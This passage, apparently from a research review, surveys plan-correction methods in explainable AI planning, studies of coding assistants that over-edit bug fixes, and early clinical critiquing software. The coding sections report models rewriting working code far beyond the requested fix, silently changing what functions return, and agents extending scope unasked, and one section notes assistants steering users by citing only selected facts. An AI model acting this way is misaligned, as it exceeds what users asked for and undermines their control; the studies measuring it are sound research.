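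When the flawed plan is the user's own, the user has to see why it fails. *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020) handles this case in software for a fire chief. The chief can propose steps that the software left out of its plan and ask why it omitted them. The software then searches for the smallest set of corrections to the chief's own model after which no plan containing those steps would work in that model.

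In the migration example, suppose the owner is wrong about the backups and also thinks that the import takes one hour when it takes three, and that the new server is in Frankfurt when it is in Dublin. If the assistant corrected only the last two beliefs, the owner would still think it was safe to delete the table early. The smallest useful explanation is that deleting the table also deletes its backups.

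Valmeekam and colleagues chose to correct only plans that can't work. Their software could also flag workable plans that are less efficient than its own, but the chief may have preferences that the software doesn't account for. An assistant following the same rule would explain why the early deletion is dangerous, but say nothing if the owner preferred a slower way to copy the table.

Learning more can also undo the smallest explanation. Suppose the person watching Fetch has learned that moving requires a tucked arm, and later learns that it also requires a crouch. They still don't know that tucking makes the robot crouch, so the robot's plan looks wrong again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation *monotonic* if learning more of the remaining facts can't undo it. A monotonic explanation for Fetch needs two facts instead of one.

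There may also be several smallest explanations. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users value some more than others even when they are equivalent in theory. So the assistant needs a way to choose between them, as it did with the two smallest reorderings of the migration.

### Working out what the user believes

Both of these methods assume that the software knows the user's model. In practice, an assistant usually sees only a request and perhaps some earlier conversation. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined real coding sessions and judged about 47% of users' instructions incomplete or wrong for the task. The agents recognised the problem and adapted in only 19.1% of those cases. They mostly followed the instruction literally or only asked for clarification.

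In one example, a program reports that a package is missing, so the user asks the agent to reinstall it. The package is already installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment, so reinstalling the package changes nothing. Ruan and colleagues call a fix that accepts the user's mistake *premise-blind repair*. Their example is a home cook who tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were stock concentrate. One model suggested a smaller edit, adding egg yolk or cornstarch to hold the mixture together, while GPT-5 explained that the paste shouldn't go into the pot at all.

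Ruan and colleagues then created 390 test scenarios in which a request rested on a false belief. When they told GPT-5.6 Sol to infer the user's beliefs and background before answering, its average score for solutions rose from 24.4 to 37.5. An instruction to reason step by step that didn't mention beliefs raised it to 26.0, so extra reasoning alone doesn't explain the gain. Giving the model ten turns of earlier conversation raised the score to 68.4. Giving models the beliefs of a different user made their solutions worse on average, which suggests a bad guess about someone's beliefs can do more harm than not guessing. A language model generated the scenarios and another scored the answers, though people agreed with the scorer in 83% of sampled solutions.

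In *Fix the Mind, Not the Move*, Hiranaka, Hsu and colleagues (2026) try to infer beliefs from actions. They give the example of a novice cook who puts a raw egg in the microwave. Telling the cook to use a pot keeps this egg from bursting, but explaining that pressure builds up in a sealed shell should also help the cook avoid a similar accident with a whole potato.

Their system, SENSEI, starts with an expert's knowledge of the task, an expert's plan and the learner's plan. It divides the knowledge into components, such as what one action requires and changes. One neural network estimates how likely the learner is to have each component wrong and flags those with a probability above 0.5. A second network then infers what the learner probably believes instead. To keep the correction minimal, the second network may change only the flagged components, and training penalises it for changing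 any that the learner already has right.

Hiranaka and colleagues tested SENSEI on making breakfast, cooking soup in a version of the game Overcooked, and operating a planetary rover. The simulated learners confused objects such as salt and sugar, ignored hazards, or lacked a skill such as opening a can. SENSEI had trained only on learners with one misconception, but the tests included learners with two or three. The figures below are F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine recall (the share of real misconceptions SENSEI found and corrected) with precision (the share of its flags that were right).

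| Task | Recall | Precision | F1, SENSEI | F1, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakfast | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.13 |
| Overcooked | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rover | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.00 |

GPT-5.2 had no special training for these tasks and is no longer a current model, so its scores don't say much about today's assistants.

Twenty people then played the soup game. The researchers gave each player two misconceptions, mostly by not telling them things such as how to open a locked door. After a first attempt, the players read SENSEI's tips and tried again. SENSEI found 89.5% of the gaps, but only 55.5% of its corrections were right. The overlap between the players' steps and the expert's rose from 0.736 to 0.844. Players reported an average of 1.9 helpful tips and 1.6 unhelpful ones, but still rated the tips 4.27 out of 5 for helpfulness.

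No comparison group tried again without tips, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. The players also repeated the same task, so the study can't show that corrected knowledge carries over to a new one, and this carryover is the main argument for correcting beliefs. Finally, the players lacked information but didn't hold a firm opinion. A shop owner who is sure about the backups may be harder to persuade.

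SENSEI keeps each correction small but can still make several unnecessary ones. Raising its threshold brought precision above 80% in the simulations, but SENSEI then found only about 60% of the misconceptions. It also treats the expert's way of doing the task as correct, and Hiranaka and colleagues warn that it could penalise people who have found a different method that works.

### Predicting failure before explaining anything

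A false belief doesn't always lead to a bad plan. Someone who doesn't know about an oil spill in the kitchen is safe if they never go near it. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) therefore stays silent about a false belief until the belief blocks what the person is doing. When David can't find an apple because he is wrong about where it is, the robot fetches it from the refrigerator.

Waiting works in the apple example, but it can be dangerous when the next step is irreversible. Caglar and Sreedharan (2024), in *HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetry*, imagine a person who wants to switch on either of two ovens. Oil blocks the way to the right-hand oven, and a one-way door leads to that side of the kitchen. If the assistant waits until it is confident that the person is heading for the oil, the person will already have gone through the door. A warning will then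 stop them from slipping, but they can't get back to the other oven.

To estimate the risk earlier, the assistant keeps two models, one with the person's beliefs and the other with the actual state of the kitchen. It assumes that people usually choose shorter plans:

probability of a plan ∝ e^(−number of steps)

Suppose the person sees only two routes, one with eight steps to the right-hand oven and one with nine steps to the left-hand oven. The shorter route then has a probability of about 73%. As the person moves, the assistant updates this estimate based on the steps observed so far. The probability of failure is the combined probability of all the plans that work in the person's model but fail in the real kitchen. Caglar and Sreedharan found a way to calculate it without listing every plan.

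The assistant next looks for the smallest set of facts that would rule out every failing plan the person might still choose. This set can shrink as the person commits to a route, because fewer plans remain possible. A later explanation can therefore be shorter, but may come too late to help.

To choose the moment, the assistant compares the cost of speaking now with the expected cost of waiting one more step:

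cost of waiting = probability that the plan will fail × expected cost after the next step

If the next step would make failure unavoidable, waiting risks the full penalty for failure. Otherwise, it risks only the penalty for explaining later. In the earlier figures, the penalty is 100 for lost orders and 5 for a comment. Suppose the assistant is watching the owner work without having seen the plan, and estimates a 20% chance that the owner will lose the orders. While the owner is exporting the table, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is less than the 5 for commenting now, so the assistant can stay quiet. If the next command will delete the only good copy, the expected penalty for waiting is 0.2 × 100 = 20, so the assistant should speak.

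Caglar and Sreedharan tested this on four standard planning problems with simulated users. An assistant that waited until failure was more likely than success spoke too late in 72 to 96% of cases, depending on the problem. The assistant that looked one step ahead was never too late, but it usually spoke very early. The paper doesn't report how often its warnings were needless, so a method that interrupted everyone immediately might have looked just as good. With the more exact planner, the calculations took between one minute and half an hour on average, much too slow to help someone walking across a kitchen.

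### Effort, learning and steering

Explaining the backups adds only one sentence to a small edit. If the assistant gives only the explanation, the owner also has to work out a new order. Either way, the owner has much less work to do than if they had to judge an alternative such as replication.

An explanation might also keep the false belief out of the owner's next plan, although there is still little evidence of this from people. The assistant can combine an edit with an explanation by moving the deletion to the end and telling the owner that deleting the table also deletes its backups. This is probably the best response when a false belief has caused a fault that a small edit can fix.

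It can also tell the owner what would make the original plan work. *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) distinguishes explaining why a plan fails from saying what would have to change for it to succeed. A robot might explain that it can't open locked doors and that door B is locked. Or it might say it could take the expected route if someone unlocked the door and switched on the corridor lights. If it gives both answers together, it also has to mention that it can't move in the dark, to explain why it needs the lights on. In a study with 90 people, the three kinds of answer differed significantly in clarity and in how easily people could act on them, but not in trust or mental effort.

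The main risk in proposing another goal is that the assistant steers the user. A small edit keeps the user's goal, whereas an alternative can replace it with one that is easier for the assistant or more profitable for its developer. Correcting a belief seems safer because the user makes the next plan. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) counts correcting misinformation as support for a user's agency, even when it means pushing back. But explanations can steer people too, since an assistant may change the user's mind without saying anything false if it mentions only the facts that count against the plan.

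Disclosing whose interests a suggestion serves may not protect people either. Caglar describes a study in which 120 people chose routes for a robot whose designer wanted it to pass advertisements. In the first set of scenarios, 55.8% of those told only about the robot's abilities chose the ad-free route, compared with 18.3% of those also told about the designer's aim. In the second set, the figures were 35% and 9.2%. The disclosure also made people trust the designer more. Some participants seem to have thought their job was to serve the designer, as one worried about "failing the brief". The ads also took little of their time, so people with more to lose might have resisted.

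### How many options to offer

SALT proposes a single substitute, which is quick to read, but how good it is depends heavily on the similarity measure. In the test with ten kitchen objects, the best substitute was usually in each measure's top three, even if not first, so offering three would have helped. People can compare three bowls at a glance, though they would need much longer to compare three migration plans.

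RADAR-X shows how quickly the number of options can grow. In its main example, the fire chief wants to send both small and big engines, and both post on social media and address the press. The chief can do only one of each pair. The software can respond in three ways:

- It can offer one plan that keeps as many of the chief's steps as possible.
- It can show the two conflicts and ask the chief to settle each one.
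- It can list all four combinations that work.

With five such conflicts, the full list would have 32 combinations, but the chief would still have only five questions to answer. The single plan needs no answers because the software settles every conflict. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) confirms that the software simply picks one of the largest workable combinations. That is reasonable when the chief doesn't mind which engines go. If the choice matters, the chief should make it, but a single "closest" plan doesn't show that there was a choice to make.

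Asking open questions isn't always better. In a pilot study, Fouilhé and colleagues found that lay users often struggled to think of questions about a plan, so the researchers made the system suggest some. For the shop owner, a good compromise might be to ask one question about the most important fact, such as whether the shop can close for the night. If it can, the assistant needs to offer only the reordered plan with a closure added; otherwise, replication becomes the main option.

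The wording should make clear what the owner would give up. "You can stay open, but you'll have to set up replication" describes a trade-off that "use replication instead" makes sound like a repair. If the assistant recommends one option, it should explain how that option serves the owner's goal, so that the owner can notice if the assistant has misunderstood the goal. Designers of prescribing software face similar choices about how to word a suggested substitute drug, and their users have less time to read it.

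The list should also include "none of these", followed by a question about what is missing. If the assistant had made SALT's annotators choose a replacement for the red mug, more than a third would have ended up with something they didn't want. A refusal is also useful because it may mean that the assistant has misunderstood the user's purpose.

That is different from going ahead with the original plan. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) accepts that a user may compare their plan with every plan the planner produces and decide their own is better. The owner should be able to say "none of these, because I have a tested backup on another machine", and the assistant should then check whether the early deletion is still a problem.

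## Coding assistants that change more than was asked

An assistant may find the flaw in a plan, correctly decide to edit the plan, and still change far more than the flaw requires. When coding assistants repair short functions, they often rewrite working code around a tiny bug. In larger projects, much of what they add is tests and documentation, which developers may welcome.

### Sixty lines for a one-line bug

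Zhu and colleagues took 400 short, working Python functions and broke each one with one or two small changes from a fixed list, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, shifting the end of a range by one, or swapping `max` and `min`. They kept only the broken versions that failed the function's tests, then asked models to fix them.

One of these functions needed only one line changed. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and wrote 60 new ones, which checked the inputs, converted data types, handled missing values and resampled a curve. The result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Zhu and colleagues gave this function to 20 models. Among those that repaired it in all five attempts, the median patch added between 2 and 60 lines, depending on the model, and newer models didn't always add fewer lines than their predecessors.

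The average excess edit distance was 0.195 across all 400 functions and 50 model settings (counting a model with and without extended reasoning as two), meaning that models changed roughly a fifth of the function beyond the change it needed. Zhu and colleagues stress that a model can repair many functions and still over-edit, as GPT-5.5 did. In their full results, though, the models that repaired the most functions generally made smaller edits, so over-editing doesn't seem to be a side effect of ability on this kind of task.

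Some bugs led to much more rewriting than others. Models rewrote the most when fixing errors in a *slice*, the notation for taking part of a list, such as its second to fifth items. They repaired 87.4% of these errors, but with an average excess of 0.353. Wrong list positions, reversed sort orders and inverted conditions also led to large rewrites. Zhu and colleagues think the reason is ambiguity. A slice that is off by one might be a slip, or it might suggest that the programmer never considered short lists. A model that treats it as an oversight about short lists will add checks for them.

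The researchers had GPT-5.5 label what the extra code did in 530 working repairs with very high excess distances. About 64% added broad checks or fallbacks, and 63% solved the task afresh instead of patching the old solution. More worryingly, 35% changed what the function returned, wrote or modified. For example, one function saved processor measurements with one record per line, and GPT-5.5's repair saved them all as a single array. The repair passed the tests, but a program that reads those records line by line would probably stop working. The 35% is a rough figure because five models that labelled a sample of 500 repairs agreed only moderately on this category, though they agreed well on most others.

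### Asking for a smaller edit

The basic request in these experiments was "What is wrong? Fix and complete my function." In a second round, Zhu and colleagues also asked the model to "keep as much of the original code as possible". This reduced the excess distance in all 50 settings. The extra branching and nesting that repairs added fell by 26.6%, and the share of functions repaired went up slightly:

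| Model (without extended reasoning) | Repaired, basic request | Repaired, with instruction | Excess, basic request | Excess, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.8% | 93.2% | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.8% | 87.0% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.8% | 83.5% | 0.299 | 0.157 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.5% | 77.0% | 0.275 | 0.210 |
| Average of all 50 settings | 81.5% | 83.7% | 0.195 | 0.131 |

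The word "complete" may partly explain the large edits, since it suggests the function is unfinished. Both versions of the request contained the word, so the comparison between them is fair, but a user who wrote only "fix the bug" might get smaller edits to begin with.

Stricter wording reduced the edits further. With the smaller model Qwen3-14B, the excess was 0.123 for the basic request and 0.074 with the instruction to keep the original code. It fell to 0.035 when the prompt asked for the smallest possible patch and to 0.024 with a limit of three lines. With the three-line limit, the model repaired slightly fewer functions than with the other instructions, but at least as many as with the basic request.

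Extended reasoning was much less reliable. With the basic request, it made most models' edits slightly smaller but GPT-5.5's repairs more complex. When the request included an instruction to keep the original code, reasoning helped Grok 4.3 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but led DeepSeek V3.2 to change more. Larger models didn't consistently change less either. In one model family, the excess rose from 0.108 in the 14-billion-parameter version to 0.127 in the 32-billion-parameter version.

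Together these results suggest that models can make small edits but don't do so by default. Zhu and colleagues say the model behaves as though someone had asked it for robust code. Input checks and fallbacks might be reasonable in code written from scratch, but they are out of place in a function that needs only a one-character fix.

### Training models to make small edits

Users won't always remember to ask for a small edit, so Zhu and colleagues tried to train the habit into a model with 4 billion parameters. They compared four methods:

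- *Supervised fine-tuning* trained the model to copy the known minimal repairs.
- *Rejection-sampled fine-tuning* trained it to copy its own working repairs, choosing those with the smallest edits.
- *Preference training* showed it pairs of its own working repairs and taught it to prefer the smallest edit to the largest.
- *Reinforcement learning* let it attempt repairs and rewarded those that worked and stayed small.

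They then tested the models on 20 kinds of bug not included in the training, and on a separate test of general coding ability, where the original model had scored 32.6%.

| Training method | New kinds of bug repaired | Excess edit distance | General coding score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 45.8% | −0.008 | 17.7% |
| Rejection-sampled fine-tuning | 78.0% | 0.107 | 25.7% |
| Preference training | 78.7% | 0.092 | 28.0% |
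| Reinforcement learning | 78.2% | 0.050 | 33.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning mostly taught the model to undo particular kinds of damage. The model repaired 93.2% of familiar bugs with almost no excess changes, but it repaired fewer than half of the unfamiliar ones and lost nearly half of its general coding score. Its tiny excess distance is calculated only from successful repairs, so it is weak evidence of how useful the model would be.

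Reinforcement learning preserved the model's other abilities and generalized best. It also worked when Zhu and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and kept the original ones fixed, so they concluded that making small edits is more a preference than a new skill. On real Java bugs written by people, the trained model changed 35 tokens per repair, down from 52 before training. It repaired only 7.0% of these bugs, compared with 7.4% before training, so the result is stronger evidence that the model makes smaller edits than that it is useful.

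*QiMeng-PRepair* (2026), which also trained models with a reward for smaller edits, reports a similar gain of up to 34.24% in its measure of precise repair on single functions. The paper suggests that larger projects may need this training less, because models there usually write a patch instead of the whole file. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments, the model had to write out the entire function, so rewriting a line took no more effort than copying it.

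### Larger patches in whole projects

Patches for whole projects are still large. In *Refine After Generation*, Luo, Keung and colleagues (2026) examined 28 repair systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with tests that a successful patch must pass. Every system's successful patches were larger on average than the developers' own. The median system changed 122% more lines than the developers and added 44% more branching.

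Goel and colleagues later found almost the same ratio with newer models, but reached a milder conclusion. They studied 7,660 successful patches by 18 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, all working through GitHub's command-line coding agent. Of these, 6,728 came from SWE-bench Verified, where the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer. The ratio was only 1.09 outside test files and 0.86 in the code itself, so the median model changed slightly less code than the developer did.

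Of the extra blocks in these patches, 61% were edits to tests, 13% were documentation, 5% were comments or formatting, and 21% were code. The benchmark replaces the test files before grading, so all test edits count as extra, even if they were useful.

Many of the tests the agents added were useful. Goel and colleagues planted 1,962 small bugs in the patched code. The agents' tests caught 68.1% of them, compared with 45.6% for the project's existing tests in the same files and 77.1% for the benchmark's tests. The agents' tests also caught 102 bugs that the benchmark's tests missed. Someone still has to read and maintain the agents' tests, but they are very different from 60 lines of unrequested code in a working function.

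Luo and colleagues' results fit this explanation less well. Half of their systems had edited tests or left debugging scripts in seven or fewer of their successful patches. OpenHands did so in 6 of 359, yet its patches were still 127% larger than the developers'. The older models in these systems may simply have written more code. Luo and colleagues also average the ratios from each task, so a single task where the developer changed one line and the agent changed twenty raises the result a lot. For code, Goel and colleagues use the ratio of total lines instead, so such tasks matter much less.

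### How much of the code was needed

Goel and colleagues used the benchmark's tests to judge whether each block of code was necessary. The agents scored slightly higher than the developers, with an average necessity precision of 0.887 against 0.864. Eleven of the 18 models scored higher than the developers, four showed no clear difference, and three versions of Gemini Flash scored lower.

An average score of 0.887 means that about 11% of the code blocks in a patch were unneeded, but this probably understates the problem. A patch with only one block always scores 1, because removing that block undoes the fix, and half of the developers' patches have only one block. Among patches with at least two blocks, agents averaged about 0.75 and developers about 0.73, so roughly a quarter of the blocks were unneeded.

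When Goel and colleagues ran small scripts with and without each block of code, 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed the program's behaviour, often by raising or hiding an error on inputs close to those in the bug report, so reviewers can't safely skip them.

The same scripts show that the comparison with developers reverses under the stricter check because that check uses the developer's patch as its standard. A developer's block always matches that patch, so it passes if it changes behaviour at all. Of the 432 developer blocks that the tests had marked as unneeded, 363 changed behaviour, so the check reclassified all 363 as needed. Of the agents' 3,559 such blocks, 3,151 changed behaviour, but only 1,263 matched the developer's patch, so the rest still counted as unneeded. The reclassification raised the developers' score from 0.864 to 0.970, but the agents' score only from 0.887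 to 0.925.

The largest group of agent blocks, 1,586, changed behaviour that the developer had left alone. Some of these changes are probably harmful surprises, and others may handle a case that the developer forgot. Only someone who knows what the project needs could tell them apart. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, tests that come with a real patch may also be too strict, because they were written to check that particular change. Removing a block could make such a test fail even if users of the program would never miss the block. The safest reading is that agents and developers leave similar amounts of unneeded code, but that the agents' unneeded code more often changes things nobody asked about.

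Long tasks leave more room for extra changes. DeepSWE has 113 larger tasks, mostly feature additions, in five programming languages. Code made up 58% of the extra blocks on DeepSWE, compared with 21% on SWE-bench Verified. Agents and developers again had similar necessity scores, 0.797 and 0.785.

### Where the extra code comes from

Goel and colleagues traced each of 3,987 unneeded code blocks to the step where an agent wrote it. Agents wrote 83% of the blocks as part of what they presented as the fix. Only 154 were left over from debugging, such as temporary print statements. The researchers had expected such leftovers to make up much of the unneeded code, which would have been easy to fix by having the agent clean up before it finished.

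This agrees with what Zhu and colleagues found in single functions. In both settings, the model adds the extra checks and changes the behaviour because it treats both as part of a good repair.

The amount of unneeded code varies by model, even among models that solve problems equally well. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash both solved about 81% of SWE-bench Verified, but Claude left 0.34 unneeded code blocks per task and Gemini left 1.23. Across all 18 models, the share of tasks solved had almost no relation to how necessary the code was. On DeepSWE, though, models that solved more tasks tended to leave more unneeded code. Luo and colleagues also found that the higher-ranked systems in their study wrote larger patches than the lower-ranked ones.

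Repeated revision may also contribute. In Luo and colleagues' comparison, systems that revised their patches repeatedly changed 406% more lines than developers, compared with 96% more for the other systems. *Adversarial Review* (2026) describes an example. A single agent had solved a task with a 24-line patch that passed the tests. When the system also included a reviewer and a critic, the reviewer asked what would happen if the user called a certain function separately. The critic didn't object that this was outside the task, so the agent added the function and removed an existing setting. The patch grew to 32 lines and failed.

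### Trimming a finished patch

If the extra code comes with the fix, an assistant could remove it afterwards. Goel and colleagues tried several ways to do this without using the benchmark's tests, which a real assistant wouldn't have. Stopping as soon as the agent's own tests passed made little difference, because the agent had already written most of the unneeded code by then.

They then tried *self-audit*, which asks a model to justify every block of its patch and drop those it can't justify. They also tried *pruning*, which removes one block at a time and leaves it out if the available tests still pass. Judged by the stricter check, the results were:

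| Method | Unneeded code blocks removed | Removed blocks that were unneeded | Patches that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-audit | 35.5% | 65.7% | 98.2% |
| Pruning with the agent's own tests | 66.5% | 39.6% | 86.6% |
| Pruning with the agent's and the project's tests | 67.3% | 46.3% | 89.1% |

Pruning finds nearly twice as much unneeded code as self-audit, but more than half of what it removes was needed. Even with the better set of tests, it broke about one patch in nine, usually because no test covered the behaviour it removed. It could also be used on only 2,495 patches, because the others had no suitable tests. Self-audit misses most of the unneeded code but rarely breaks anything. It seems the better default for a developer who will review the patch anyway, since a leftover unnecessary line is usually less trouble than a broken fix.

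Luo and colleagues trained a separate model, RECAP, to rewrite finished patches more briefly. They trained it on 5,540 examples, many of which they made by having a language model inflate a developer's short patch. Patches from four repair systems were on average 242% larger than the developers' before RECAP rewrote them, and 4% larger afterward. Depending on the system, the number of tasks solved changed by between −4 and +24 out of 500.

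Those totals combine losses and gains, since RECAP broke 19 to 28 working patches per system and repaired 23 to 43 that had failed. Additions seem to have caused some of the original failures, so trimming a patch can make it more correct as well as easier to read.

RECAP solved 332 tasks on average, but only 276 when the researchers trained it to copy short patches and left out the later preference training. An untrained version of the same model solved 293. As with Zhu and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning, the model had learned to make small edits but not to recognize when they wouldn't work.

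### Why an instruction helps in one study and not the other

Luo and colleagues conclude that telling a system to keep its patch small barely helps. Systems with this explicit instruction changed 209% more lines than developers did, and systems without it changed 191% more. Zhu and colleagues found a clear improvement, but the two studies made different comparisons.

Zhu and colleagues gave the same model the same function with and without the instruction, so the instruction probably caused the difference. Luo and colleagues compared systems that also differed in their models, tools and methods, and they describe their result as an association. Developers may also have added the instruction because their system's patches were too large.

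Their other experiments suggest that a request can shrink a patch for a whole project but can also break working repairs. When they asked Claude 4.5 Sonnet to shorten finished patches, the patches became much smaller, but each repair system lost between 29 and 44 of the tasks it had solved. In the short functions, asking for a smaller edit had slightly increased the number of repairs that worked.

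The size of the correct fix probably explains much of this. The bugs Zhu and colleagues used can usually be fixed by changing one or two tokens, so a model that changes very little has a good chance of being right. One model they trained was rewarded only for small edits, and it still repaired 77.5% of the functions. Fixing a real bug may require matching changes in several files, and a model pushed toward small edits can leave one out.

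An agent in a large project also takes many steps after reading its instructions, and each failed attempt gives it a reason to add something. Repeating the request when the agent reviews its finished patch might work better than stating it only at the start. Goel and colleagues planned to test an instruction to preserve existing code in whole projects but have not done so, so its effect there is uncertain.

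### What maintainers accept

Passing tests doesn't show that a project's maintainers would want a patch. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five models. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written each patch.

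The maintainers also reviewed 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently want different things or apply their standards inconsistently. After adjusting for this, METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests.

Maintainers could give three main reasons for refusing a patch: it didn't really solve the problem, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. The last reason covers both verbose code and code that ignores the project's conventions, so it's impossible to tell how many patches they refused for changing too much. A patch can also fail review because it is too narrow. The study asked maintainers to ignore missing tests, although they would normally expect them. Some of the additions that make the newer agents' patches look large might therefore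 help those patches get accepted.

The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now old. The agents also had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what models can do. The result is still good evidence that passing the tests is a low standard for a correction.

*Prompting LLMs for Code Editing* (Nam, Omran and colleagues, 2025) used Google's logs of developers' everyday work to study a feature that rewrites a selected piece of code on request. After accepting an edit, developers' most common next action in the same code was to delete something (32.9%). After rejecting one, they most often typed (33.5%), and they deleted something 20.1% of the time. Some of the extra deletion after accepted edits was probably developers trimming the edit, but the logs don't record the reasons for deletions.

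Nam and colleagues also looked at 72 requests that had led to unsatisfactory edits. Only 6 were unclear about where to make the change or how far it should extend. Far more left out details such as a name or value, or didn't say which method to use. Asking users to state the scope of an edit would therefore have prevented few of these unsatisfactory edits.

### The case for changing more

A developer who asks for one fix may benefit from others. The same mistake may occur in three more places, or the function may have no tests, so the bug could return unnoticed. An assistant that has just read the code is well placed to deal with these problems, and the developer may never look at that file again.

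A narrow fix can also cause trouble later. *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (2026) describes a Python library that needed to work with a newer version of the language. The developer defined the old names once for the whole file. An agent changed only the lines that the task used, and its patch passed the tests for that task and the next one. But later code in the project relied on the developer's definitions. When the agent returned for a third task, 8 of 10 tests failed because those names didn't exist in its version.

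The example somewhat favours the developer, because the researchers took the later code from the project's real history. The programmers who wrote that code were building on the developer's version, and would presumably have written it differently if they had been building on the agent's. But repairing a whole file does save the next person from having to find the lines that a smaller repair missed.

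Still, the assistant can usually report these things without changing them. It can fix the bug, mention that the same mistake appears in three other places, and offer to correct those too. Anthropic's published rules for Claude take a similar position on other bugs it notices. A report takes a sentence or two to read, whereas someone has to review an unrequested change along with the fix. If the assistant is wrong about the other three places, a mistaken sentence does much less damage than three mistaken edits. However, a busy developer may ignore the report.

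*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) applies similar reasoning to questions. If a developer asks why a function is slow, the agent should explain the cause and leave the code alone. Under this standard, even a one-line improvement can be too much, because the agent has decided for the developer that the diagnosis is right and the fix is worth making.

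Reporting a larger change isn't enough when the requested fix can't work without it. Suppose a developer limits an agent to one file, and the agent discovers that the bug is in another. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (2026) lists three designs: forbid the agent to exceed the limit, have it ask for an extension, or let it extend the limit itself and record why. When the developer is available, asking seems best, because the question is short and the developer may explain why they set the limit.

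### From code to plans

Repairing code is only a proxy for correcting someone's plan, and the most useful lesson to carry over is probably why models over-edit. A model that treats extra checks and fallbacks as part of a good repair may also add them to the shop owner's five steps. Asked to make the migration safe, it could return fifteen steps, including a new monitoring system, a review of user permissions and a rehearsal on a spare server. Each addition would be easy to defend, but the owner would have to read them all to find out that only the deletion needed to move. Asking the assistant to keep as much of the original plan as possible might help, although none of these studies tested that.

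The remedies carry over less well to plans. Pruning requires rerunning tests after each removal, and nobody can run the migration twenty times to see which steps it needs. That leaves self-audit, which found only about a third of the unneeded code even when the model could see the entire patch and the problem it was meant to solve. A plan also depends on things the assistant can't see, such as whether the shop will be open that night.

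Additions can also be more of a burden in a plan than in code. An added test in a software project usually sits in its own file and leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. An added check in the migration takes up the owner's evening and may keep the shop closed for longer. But without a check, the orders can be lost permanently, while a developer can usually restore the previous version of the code. A reasonable assistant might therefore add fewer optional steps to a plan than it adds tests to a program, but insist more firmly on the step that protects against permanent loss.

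Finally, the functions in Zhu and colleagues' experiments came with a description of what they should do, and their users had no reason to prefer the broken version. But the shop owner may have chosen an odd-looking step deliberately. Developers also have reasons for odd-looking choices, but the benchmarks mostly leave those reasons out, because a patch counts as successful if it passes the tests.

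Researchers could build a closer test by taking plans that work, swapping two steps, and measuring how much an assistant changes besides swapping them back. They would need to have people judge whether each corrected plan was safe, and to ask the plans' owners which extra changes they wanted.

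## Critiques, alerts and hard stops in clinical software

Doctors, like developers, often have good reasons for steps that look odd, and in the early 1980s a few researchers built critiquing systems to allow for this. Hospitals later adopted blunter methods, including pop-up warnings and hard stops. More recently, clinics in Kenya have tested a language model that comments on clinicians' decisions during patient visits.

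### Reviewing the doctor's own plan

Perry Miller's program ATTENDING reviewed an anaesthetist's plan before an operation. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) describes its main job as identifying and discussing the plan's risks and the trade-offs between them. For example, a patient with asthma may need an emergency operation soon after a meal. Putting in a breathing tube quickly keeps stomach contents out of the lungs, but the tube can also set off an asthma attack. Two good anaesthetists might handle this differently, so a program that accepted only one answer would sometimes criticise a sound plan.

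Langlotz and Shortliffe (1983), in *Adapting a Consultation System to Critique User Plans*, did something similar with ONCOCIN, a Stanford program that recommended cancer treatments. Doctors had complained that they had to override the program's recommendation even when they wanted something only slightly different. The adapted version worked like this:

1. The doctor enters the treatment they intend to give.
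2. The program works out its own recommendation from the patient's record.
3. It compares the two plans.
4. It comments only on differences that matter clinically, and explains them.

The program could stay silent if the doctor planned a dose of 98 mg and the program would have chosen 100 mg. But if the doctor planned a full dose for a patient whose white blood cell count had dropped sharply, the program could point out the low count and explain why a smaller dose would be safer. The fourth step is the hardest to design because someone has to decide in advance which differences matter.

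The designers had several reasons to expect doctors to accept critiquing more readily. *ATTENDING*, another of Miller's papers, argues that other systems in effect tried to tell physicians what to do, and that critiquing might avoid some of the social, medical and legal drawbacks. Critiquing can also take less of the doctor's time. Shortliffe's earlier program, MYCIN, asked a series of questions before giving advice on infections, and a consultation could have taken half an hour or more when its computer was busy.

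The early evidence for this was thin. Miller's program was used experimentally to teach trainee anaesthetists, who expect criticism and may accept it more easily than a senior doctor would. Some support came later from TraumAID, a program for treating injured patients. In an early pilot, doctors disliked seeing its entire plan all the time, so its developers built a version that commented on the doctors' orders instead. Its judgments of plans predicted how human judges rated the same cases, but that doesn't show whether patients did better.

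### Warnings that clinicians click past

The prescribing software that hospitals later adopted usually works more simply. It checks each order against lists of allergies, dose limits and dangerous drug combinations, and displays a warning if it finds a problem. The warning is still a comment, because the clinician can override it, but the software often has little information about whether the problem matters for that patient.

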